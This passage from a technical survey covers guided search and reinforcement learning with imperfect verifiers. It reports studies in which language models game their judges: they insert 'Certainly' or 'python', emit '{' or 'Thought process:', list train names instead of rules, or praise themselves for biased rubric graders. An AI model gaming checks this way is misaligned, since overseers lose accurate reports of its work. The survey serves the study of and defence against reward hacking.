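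Their method leaves developers to decide by trial and error when to backtrack and how far. Rohatgi and colleagues instead take a rule from older work on counting. In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to sample solutions to a self-reducible problem with an oracle that counts them. For SAT, the oracle counts the satisfying assignments with x1 true and those with x1 false. We then set x1 at random in proportion to the two counts and go on to x2. A value function replaces these counts. For a generator of random bits, it is the fraction of completions that are good.

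If the counts are only approximate, the errors compound as in the a/b/c example. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum solved this in 1989 with a random walk that can also unset the latest variable. The walk samples as accurately as we like in polynomial time, even if the counts are wrong by a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, extends this walk to language models. Let $\hat V$ be the judge's score. From a partial output $y_{1:h}$, the walk takes one of these steps:

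- add the token $y_{h+1}$, with weight $\pi(y_{h+1} \mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h+1})$
- erase the latest token, with weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})$

The walk chooses its next move in proportion to the weights. (In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, it also stays where it is half the time.) With the lagging judge, the walk erases a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 41% of the time, so 1s accumulate.

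The walk corrects for a poor judge through the way it weights its moves. Each partial output is a point, joined to the output one token shorter by a link of weight $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$. At each point, VGB chooses a link with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's links. A finished output has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$. That expression does not include the scores of unfinished outputs, so errors in those scores change how long the walk takes but not which finished outputs it favours, as long as the walk can still reach every good output.

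*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) proves the same property for generators of continuous data. Replacing the judge of intermediate states changes how often the process visits those states, but the distribution of finished outputs stays exact.

### What the guarantees require

Suppose every score for an unfinished output is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, and the judge of finished outputs is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB then comes within a distance $\delta$ of the target distribution after about

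$$H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\log(1/\delta)$$

steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished output, so we may need to rerun it on the order of $H$ times, which brings the total to about $H^3$. A known modification reduces this to $H^2$. Even a perfect value function doesn't make VGB fast, because forward and backward steps are then equally likely, and a walk with no preferred direction needs about $H^2$ steps to cover a distance of $H$.

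A judge whose scores are off by up to a factor of two multiplies the bound by 16, but the final accuracy does not get worse with length. The condition is still demanding because no positive number is within a factor of two of zero, so the judge must score every dead end exactly zero.

A second theorem requires the judge to be accurate only on average. Both $\hat V/V^*$ and $V^*/\hat V$ must average at most $1+\varepsilon$ over the beginnings of outputs from the target distribution. The number of steps rises to about $H^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$, and the guarantee is weaker. Except for outputs that make up a share $\delta$ of the target distribution, every output is at most $48H(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$ times rarer than under that distribution. For 100 tokens, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that factor is 192,000, which is far better than an exponential factor but of little direct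 use to somebody who wants one good answer.

Unlike the first theorem, this second one does not need a correct judge of finished outputs. But to turn its guarantee into good answers, we would draw many outputs from VGB and use such a judge to keep the best. If the final judge is wrong, the walk still visits finished outputs in proportion to $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$, the same proportions in which a filter with that judge would return them. Guidance reduces the computation needed to find outputs that the final judge accepts, but it does not make them more likely to be correct. With the judge from the filtering example and a generator that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 4.5% of accepted outputs are correct with or without guidance.

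### Accuracy where the search is heading

The average in the second theorem is over the target distribution, but developers usually measure a judge on the generator's normal outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that accuracy on those outputs alone is not enough for any method to work.

In their example, a generator writes random bits, say 40. Each output that starts with 20 zeros has a value of about one millionth, except one with a secret ending, which has a value of about 1. The target distribution picks outputs in proportion to the generator's probability times their value, so it returns the secret one about half the time. The judge is exactly right for the first 20 bits. After that, it gives every continuation of the 20 zeros the same score, so its scores contain no information about the secret ending.

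This judge is almost always right on the generator's own outputs, because only about one in a million starts with 20 zeros and the judge is right about all the others. Its average relative error is at most about one in a million. But guidance over the first half of the output leads to the outputs that start with 20 zeros, where the judge gives no information about the last 20 bits. Any method that relies on the judge has to guess those bits, and for some secrets its chance of producing the right output is no better than one in a million.

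The same problem rules out other common measures of accuracy. Suppose the only good output is a 40-bit password. After 20 correct bits, the chance that random bits complete it is about one in a million. A judge that scores every partial output zero up to that point is never off by more than that, but it doesn't help find the first half. Measuring relative error would reveal the problem immediately.

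For long outputs, a small mean squared error is not enough either. Rohatgi and colleagues use the logarithm of the value as the score and construct cases in which the squared error is small on both the generator's outputs and the target's, but any method without access to the true standard still makes at least a quarter of the target distribution exponentially too rare. When the whole output is a single choice, the pessimistic selection method of Huang and colleagues has a guarantee that needs only a small mean squared error on the generator's outputs.

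### Backtracking in practice

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on strings of round and square brackets, where every bracket has to close in the right order. They trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then had it complete strings that began with only round ones. A second network learned the value function from 10,000 completions, and no method had access to the true standard. The table shows the results for 3,000 completions per method.

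| Method | Steps per output | Valid outputs | Different valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token by token, no backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Backtracking removed most of the errors that remained with token-by-token guidance. Keeping the best of eight candidates at each token was more accurate than VGB and took about a third as many steps, but it produced only 18 different valid strings. The momentum version, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, offers the best compromise in the table. However, it did no better than token-by-token guidance in a separate test of how closely the outputs matched the target distribution.

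That test covered 12 unusual openings and gave every method a correct check at the end. VGB matched the target better than token-by-token guidance on all 12, and on 10 it needed fewer steps than filtering whole outputs, by a factor of at most about 2.3. Filtering is still practical here because there are only 17 tokens to write and the generator completes these openings correctly 1–10% of the time.

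The gains were smaller on code. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, wrote tests for the same kind of list function, again with a correct final check. List lengths in VGB's tests were closer to the target distribution, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for token-by-token guidance. The two methods did about the same on the types of object and the number of different tests.

To save time, the program in these experiments departed slightly from the algorithm in the proofs and returned the first finished output it reached, which can bias the results. The experiments still suggest that lagging judges occur in practice. In one synthetic task, an output was valid only if several groups of bits each had an even number of ones. The network first learned to recognise a mistake one position after it happened, and much later learned to predict it. While the network could only recognise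 mistakes late, VGB found valid outputs faster than token-by-token guidance.

### Search with learned process reward models

Most step-by-step guidance in practice uses a process reward model, or PRM, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, usually in mathematics. Some PRMs predict whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, as a value function does. Many search programs use these scores in beam search, which extends several partial solutions, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. Like the SAT procedure, beam search never returns to an option it has rejected.

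*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with independent attempts by the same model, counting a problem as solved if any solution was correct. The table shows the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems, with a PRM that predicts whether each step is correct.

| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
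|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance helped when the program could return only one solution but made results much worse when it could return 32. Guidance from a judge that estimated the chance of success followed the same pattern, with smaller losses. In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by this second judge, the program had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Generating more candidates at each step did not help and sometimes made results worse.

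The comparison favours independent attempts because it assumes that somebody can recognise the one correct solution among 32. Independent attempts would lose part of their advantage if a fallible judge made the final choice.

Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared tree search with best-of-n. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its own PRM, tree search used more compute and was not significantly more accurate. The comparison used only 23 problems, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. They also found that the PRM's scores were poor estimates of the true values and became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

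One reason is that, as in best-of-n, some bad candidates score highly by accident when there are enough of them. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove that dead ends become more likely to get misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. To counter this, they choose partial solutions that still look good if the scores are somewhat wrong. Their method needs no retraining. It improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

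A judge trained only on final outcomes gets little information about early steps, and *The Critical Horizon* (2026) shows that it cannot reliably evaluate steps beyond a certain distance from the end.

Even with a perfect value function, beam search can miss the best output if outputs have graded values. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the outputs are 20 bits long. Starting with 1 guarantees a reward of about 0.002, while starting with 0 gives a one in 1,024 chance of a reward of 1. The average reward is twice as high after a 1, so beam search drops every partial output that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 partial outputs at once. Sampling in proportion to value gets the full reward at least a third of the time. If the judge instead scores each partial output by its best possible ending, as a solver can, beam search finds the optimum while keeping only one partial output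 at a time.

Sequential Monte Carlo is a less greedy alternative. It keeps $N$ partial outputs and, after each step, randomly copies or drops them according to the judge's scores, so a low-scoring one still has some chance of surviving. It does not backtrack. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves that on some tasks, even with an exact value function, its output distribution has an error on the order of $\sqrt{H}/N$, where $H$ is the output length. Longer outputs therefore require a larger $N$ to keep the error the same.

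*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that sequential Monte Carlo runs in polynomial time if the judge's error per step is at most about $1/T$ for a chain of $T$ steps. The error is the mismatch between a partial output's score and the average score of its continuations. Without guidance, or with a poor enough judge, the running time can grow exponentially. This result is consistent with VGB, which tolerates scores that are wrong by a constant factor, because $T$ relative errors of size $1/T$ multiply to a factor of at most about $e$.

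A PRM might also guide search better if it learned from the kind of reasoning that the search will produce. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, trained a PRM alongside the generator, so that its training examples changed as the generator's outputs did. This PRM guided best-of-n, beam search and a more elaborate tree search better than PRMs trained on fixed sets of labelled steps. The other PRMs also differed in their underlying models and training questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the examples up to date.

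## Training the generator on the judge's verdicts

Unlike filtering, best-of-n and step-by-step guidance, reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. It rewards some of the generator's outputs and adjusts the generator to produce more like them. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a test suite, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

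A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes several outputs for the same prompt.
2. The judge gives each output a reward of 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
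4. An update to the generator makes outputs with a positive advantage likelier and outputs with a negative one less likely.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages for accept-or-reject rewards. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the group, each accepted output has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and each rejected one $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. These are 1.73 and −0.58 when the judge accepts two outputs out of eight, and 0.58 and −1.73 when it accepts six, so an acceptance counts for more when acceptances are rare. The generator learns nothing from the group if all eight outputs get the same verdict.

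### How far training can move the generator

Best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely, but training has no such built-in limit. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original generator. In Mroueh's ideal solution, a round of training that starts from an acceptance rate of $s$ multiplies the original odds of acceptance by

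$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{s(1-s)}}\right).$$

For $s = 0.5$, that is about 7 with $\beta = 1$ and about 500 million with $\beta = 0.1$. Many developers also use clipping, which discourages large changes in any one round. But clipping compares the generator with its previous version, not the original. If each round can raise an output's probability by 20%, 76 rounds are enough to raise it a millionfold.

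Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the ideal solution with a KL penalty works like a filter. For a given prompt, it multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so the accepted outputs keep their original proportions. If 4.5% of the accepted outputs are correct before training, and the judge always gives the same output the same verdict, 4.5% are correct afterwards.

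In practice, training takes many small steps on a model that uses the same parameters for every prompt, often with little or no KL penalty. It can therefore shift probability from one accepted output to another. An output that the original generator produced once in a million draws can become almost the only one it produces. So a judge's low error rate on the original generator's outputs does not guarantee a low error rate on the trained generator's outputs.

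### Errors that average out

The damage from the judge's errors depends on whether the generator can learn a pattern in them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good, and systematic if it depends on some other feature of the prompt or output, such as its format or a particular word.

If all errors are random, $\tau$ and $f$ are the same for every output. The average reward is the judge's acceptance rate, which we can write using Youden's index $J = \tau - f$ as

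$$s = f + Jp.$$

Subtracting this average from the expected reward of each kind of output gives

$$\text{good: } \tau - s = J(1-p), \qquad \text{bad: } f - s = -Jp.$$

The gap between good and bad outputs is exactly $J$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{s(1-s)}$, so the gap becomes $J/\sigma$. In a simplified model with learning rate $\eta$, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the success rate changes over time:

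$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, the success rate rises towards 1. If $J$ is negative, it falls towards 0, and if $J$ is zero, it has no tendency to rise or fall. Random errors change how fast the generator learns but not where it ends up, provided that it sometimes gets the task right, because at $p = 0$ there are no correct answers to reinforce.

A judge can therefore be much more useful for training than for filtering. The three judges with $J = 0.93$ from the section on filtering, with false positive rates of 0%, 2% and 5%, had precisions of 100%, 49% and 29% at $p = 0.02$. In training, their values of $J/\sigma$ are 6.9, 4.8 and 3.7, so the generator initially learns about half as fast from the third judge as from the first. Random mistakes matter less in training because they largely cancel out over many thousands of verdicts, whereas a filter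 uses a single verdict to decide whether to return each output.

The same figures show why false positives can do more harm than false negatives even when $J$ is the same. When most outputs are wrong, false positives add more to the spread of rewards, which shrinks the advantages. Experiments in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) are consistent with this. A small model trained with GRPO on clean verdicts scored 48.4% on average. Adding 10% false negatives lowered the score to 47.8%, and adding 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8%.

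### How much random error training tolerates

Some generators learn well from very noisy verdicts. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed every test result in a group. Reversing a group with probability $x$ multiplies the average advantage by $1 - 2x$, so at 20% the signal keeps 60% of its strength. The model's final score was within one percentage point of training without reversals at every rate they tried up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. They tested on only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes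 a loss of nearly three points.

Reversing the results of individual programs did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a reversal rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. If all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves every advantage at zero, but reversing one program's results creates a difference that training reinforces.

The simple model also predicts too little damage in some cases. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Real training also stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse final result. In one study with a fixed budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study did not use clipping, and adding it back recovered about 6 points in a short test.

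### Errors that training can learn

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors by adding faulty rules to an exact judge. Each rule made the judge accept certain wrong answers or reject certain right ones. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers. The table shows the share of correct answers after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training.

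| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid whatever the judge rejected. When the judge rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, after which both models kept improving.

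Systematic false positives were much worse, but the two keywords had different effects. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning. Once nearly every output earned a reward, further training had little effect, and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models learned to write something resembling a program and then make up its result. Because training rewarded this habit, which produced wrong answers, the models also lost the skills they had started with.

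To predict which of these will happen, Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that the true standard would give to outputs containing it. They then trained OLMo on judges that accepted any output with a particular three-word phrase:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
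| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Accuracy tends to level off when the phrase accompanies correct answers. It collapses when the phrase is common and accompanies wrong answers. If the phrase accompanies wrong answers but is rarer, it usually disappears, since correct answers earn rewards without it.

A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a false acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect judge. Correct answers were the better strategy because they were rewarded every time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse.

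The judge's initial error rate would not have predicted these results. Egashira and colleagues took the judge that accepted nearly correct answers and changed it to accept them only on one side of the true value. The changed judge accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

### Which loophole training finds first

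Real judges have many loopholes at once. Some language-model judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as the correct answer to a maths problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of these patterns a generator will exploit first by measuring each pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{share of outputs that show the pattern} \times \text{share of these that the judge accepts},$$

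where $N$ is the number of outputs per training step. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of outputs and fools the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns fewer than one.

The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which almost never writes such patterns unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 outputs contained any of the 14 patterns under study. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it the patterns before reinforcement learning, mixing each one into its practice answers at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated the rates between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

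They then did 36 training runs with seven judges, including three runs without planted patterns. The generator exploited a pattern in 12 runs, all of which had planted patterns. The table compares three predictions based on measurements taken before training. The last column, based on the 24 runs with the four main judges, shows how often an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one.

| Ranking patterns by | First exploited pattern ranked top | Exploited ranked above unexploited |
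|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 97.4% |
| Judge's false positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Frequency in the generator's outputs alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The false positive rate alone is a good guide to which patterns are dangerous, but it often fails to identify the one that training exploits first. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest frequency.

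Lyu and colleagues checked this with six further runs, each with only two planted patterns. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures and recorded their predictions before training. In one pair, the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often than "{", but the generator wrote "{" several times as often and learned to exploit it first. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the generator would exploit first and gave a correct range for when exploitation would begin.

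High overall accuracy did not protect a judge from being exploited. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy on the generator's own answers from 0.933 to 0.979. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. Ordinary answers rarely contain these patterns, so this weakness barely affected its measured accuracy. On hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

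All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the generator had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of outputs on these problems and over 60% on easy ones, so each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem that it had on an easy one. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the generator's other outputs. Training therefore reinforces a pattern that fools the judge 40% of the time if the judge accepts 20% of other outputs, but suppresses it if the judge accepts 60% of them.

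This threshold also explains why the first exploited pattern does not always last. Once that pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to the pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts more often can displace it. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first pattern had the lower false positive rate, the other had replaced it by step 300. Blocking the first pattern may not help for long. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had originally come first, another took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

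These results come from one small generator, maths problems with integer answers, and patterns that the researchers had planted. But generators also find loopholes that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:", and another study in which five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Rubric judges

Medical advice and creative writing have no answer key, so developers often have a language model grade each output against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time in such a judge, so that it gave a bonus for particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of tasks, for eight combinations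 in total.

The generator learned to exploit the judge's bias in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally started sooner when the favoured feature was correlated with real success early in training. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two cases the feature was too rare for the generator to find in time. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge and 36.1 after training with the judge that favoured self-praise.

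Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the natural errors of rubric judges. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and had three stronger models check them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

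The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

The three stronger models are not a perfect standard, but a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's scores by a constant amount, so it could not make the gap between the two judges grow. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore uses a growing gap as its measure of exploitation.

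But a better judge cannot fix a poor rubric. Even when the model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers improved mainly in completeness but got worse in correctness, relevance and concision.

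### A program that checks the wrong thing

Judges that aren't language models can also make systematic errors. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the solver is told which trains in a set go east and must find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the proposed rule gives each train the right label, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name passes without stating any rule.

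To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule. Models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and OLMo3, sometimes gave lists, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini gave no lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. One of GPT-5's lists was worded as a rule but referred to particular cars.

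These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model. The copy rewarded by the original checker increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the copy rewarded by the renaming check did not. The original checker was a deterministic program that followed its specification exactly, but the specification left out part of the task.

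### Wrong answers shared across prompts

Whether training reinforces a judge's loophole can depend on how many prompts the loophole applies to. Li and colleagues tested this in a setting small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. A tiny model multiplied two digits from 2 to 9 and answered with a two-digit string, for a total of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the judge accepted the correct product and one wrong string, so its false positive rate was always the same. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string.

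Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when every prompt had a different wrong string, and 16% were wrong when all 64 prompts shared the same one. Accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

The difference arises because all prompts share the same parameters. When the judge accepts a wrong string on one prompt, the update also makes that string more likely on other prompts. Updates on prompts where the judge rejects the string lower its probability again. If the judge accepts the string on few prompts, its probability falls overall, but if the judge accepts it on most, its probability can rise. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own parameters.

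The amplification was less consistent than the suppression. When all prompts shared one string, the ten runs ended with between 2% and 56% accepted errors, and the median of 11% was slightly below the starting level. With larger training steps, all ten runs ended well above the starting level.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Plesner and colleagues say in their paper's title that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind one such result and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on the wrong answers gave accuracy 8 to 10 points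 lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. In a second test, on turning questions into database queries, they corrected a set of human-written answers, 62% of which contained mistakes. Accuracy was 5–12% lower when they trained on the uncorrected answers.

The two papers studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random and drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the mistakes could average out. They note that these experiments do not model a judge's persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys, which repeat the same mistake every time. On a question with a wrong key, the judge rejects every correct answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer, so $J$ is negative on that question even if the judge is good on average. Their wrong answers also came from the same model that they then trained,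 so it already tended to give them.

Plesner and colleagues' results with real judges also fit this explanation. When a language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the trained generator's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% for clean training. There was only one run per judge, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern.

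Not every systematic false positive leads to collapse. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. The amount of wrong code that passed the tests did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because the generator could not learn to produce such code at will.

If the generator can't alter the judge, an imperfect judge is therefore most likely to be good enough when its errors are close to random, or when the generator rarely writes the outputs that fool it. It is least likely to be good enough when it reliably accepts a kind of wrong output that the generator already produces. The overall error rate affects how much accuracy training loses, but it isn't enough to determine which of these cases applies.

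The evidence has clear gaps. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that all the analyses behind the $J$ factor assume independent errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on outputs for the same prompt, though the difficulty of the prompt may account for part of it.

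### What the training record cannot reveal

During training, developers see the judge's rewards but usually not the true standard. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when rising rewards hide a growing share of accepted errors. It assumes a fixed judge that accepts every good output and treats training as a smooth climb towards higher average reward.

Let $h$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let $v_G$, $v_E$ and $v_R$ be the changes to the parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of good outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Then $h$ grows exactly when

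$$(v_E - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_R) \;+\; h\,\lVert v_E - v_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0.$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour good outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over good outputs. A negative first term can keep the share of errors from growing. The second term is never negative and increases with $h$. Accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they already are, so a high share of them can reinforce itself.

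In a small simulation, the effect of training depended heavily on the share of accepted outputs that were wrong at the start. At 10%, training increased the number of correct outputs. At 30%, the number rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues found the same kind of decline in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the judge checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Gao and colleagues' curves also show the score rising while quality falls.

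Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect this. Two versions of a task can have the same judge even if every output it accepts is good in one version and some are bad in the other. The judge gives the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, updates and outputs have the same probabilities. An alarm based on this record must therefore go off equally often in both versions.

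Even if we know that some accepted outputs are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the record, because it fits more than one way of labeling them good or wrong. For any accepted output, a method that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time under one of these labelings. Automatic correction also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing good outputs. If two labelings swap the good outputs and the errors, an update that removes errors under one removes good outputs under the other.

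These results apply only when the judge's verdicts are the sole evidence of which outputs are good. A person who sees page after page of "{" knows that something has gone wrong, because they know what a solution to a maths problem looks like. Auditing a sample of outputs can provide evidence independent of the judge, as can an exact oracle like the one in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), but recording more verdicts from the same judge cannot.

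## Searching directly for outputs the judge accepts

Training gradually moves a generator away from the outputs it originally tended to produce. A direct search can ignore those tendencies from the start and look for whatever output the judge scores highest. Evolutionary search keeps the highest-scoring outputs found so far, changes them at random and scores the results. Gradient ascent calculates how the score depends on each part of an output and adjusts all the parts to raise the score. In program search, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and an evaluator scores what they produce.

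The chance of returning a badly misjudged output is at most $C\varepsilon$ if selection makes no output more than $C$ times as likely as it was under the generator. A direct search can return an output that the generator would never produce. In that case no finite $C$ exists, so the bound gives no protection.

Suppose outputs are strings of 100 bits and the judge badly overrates just one of the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ strings. At a billion random draws per second, finding it would take about 40 trillion years on average. But if the score also rises slightly with each bit that matches the overrated string, a program that flips one bit at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score will find the string after scoring 101 candidates. The SAT procedure similarly needs 101 questions for 100 variables, because each answer settles one more position. If the score stayed flat until all 100 bits matched,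 the program would do no better than random guessing.

The share of outputs the judge gets wrong therefore matters much less than the size of its worst mistake on any output the search can reach. If every score is within $\delta$ of the true quality, the highest-scoring output is within $2\delta$ of the best output scored. Best-of-n requires this accuracy only on one batch of typical outputs, while a direct search requires it on every output it might try.

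### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such searches against two image classifiers. LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits from 60,000 examples and had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test images.

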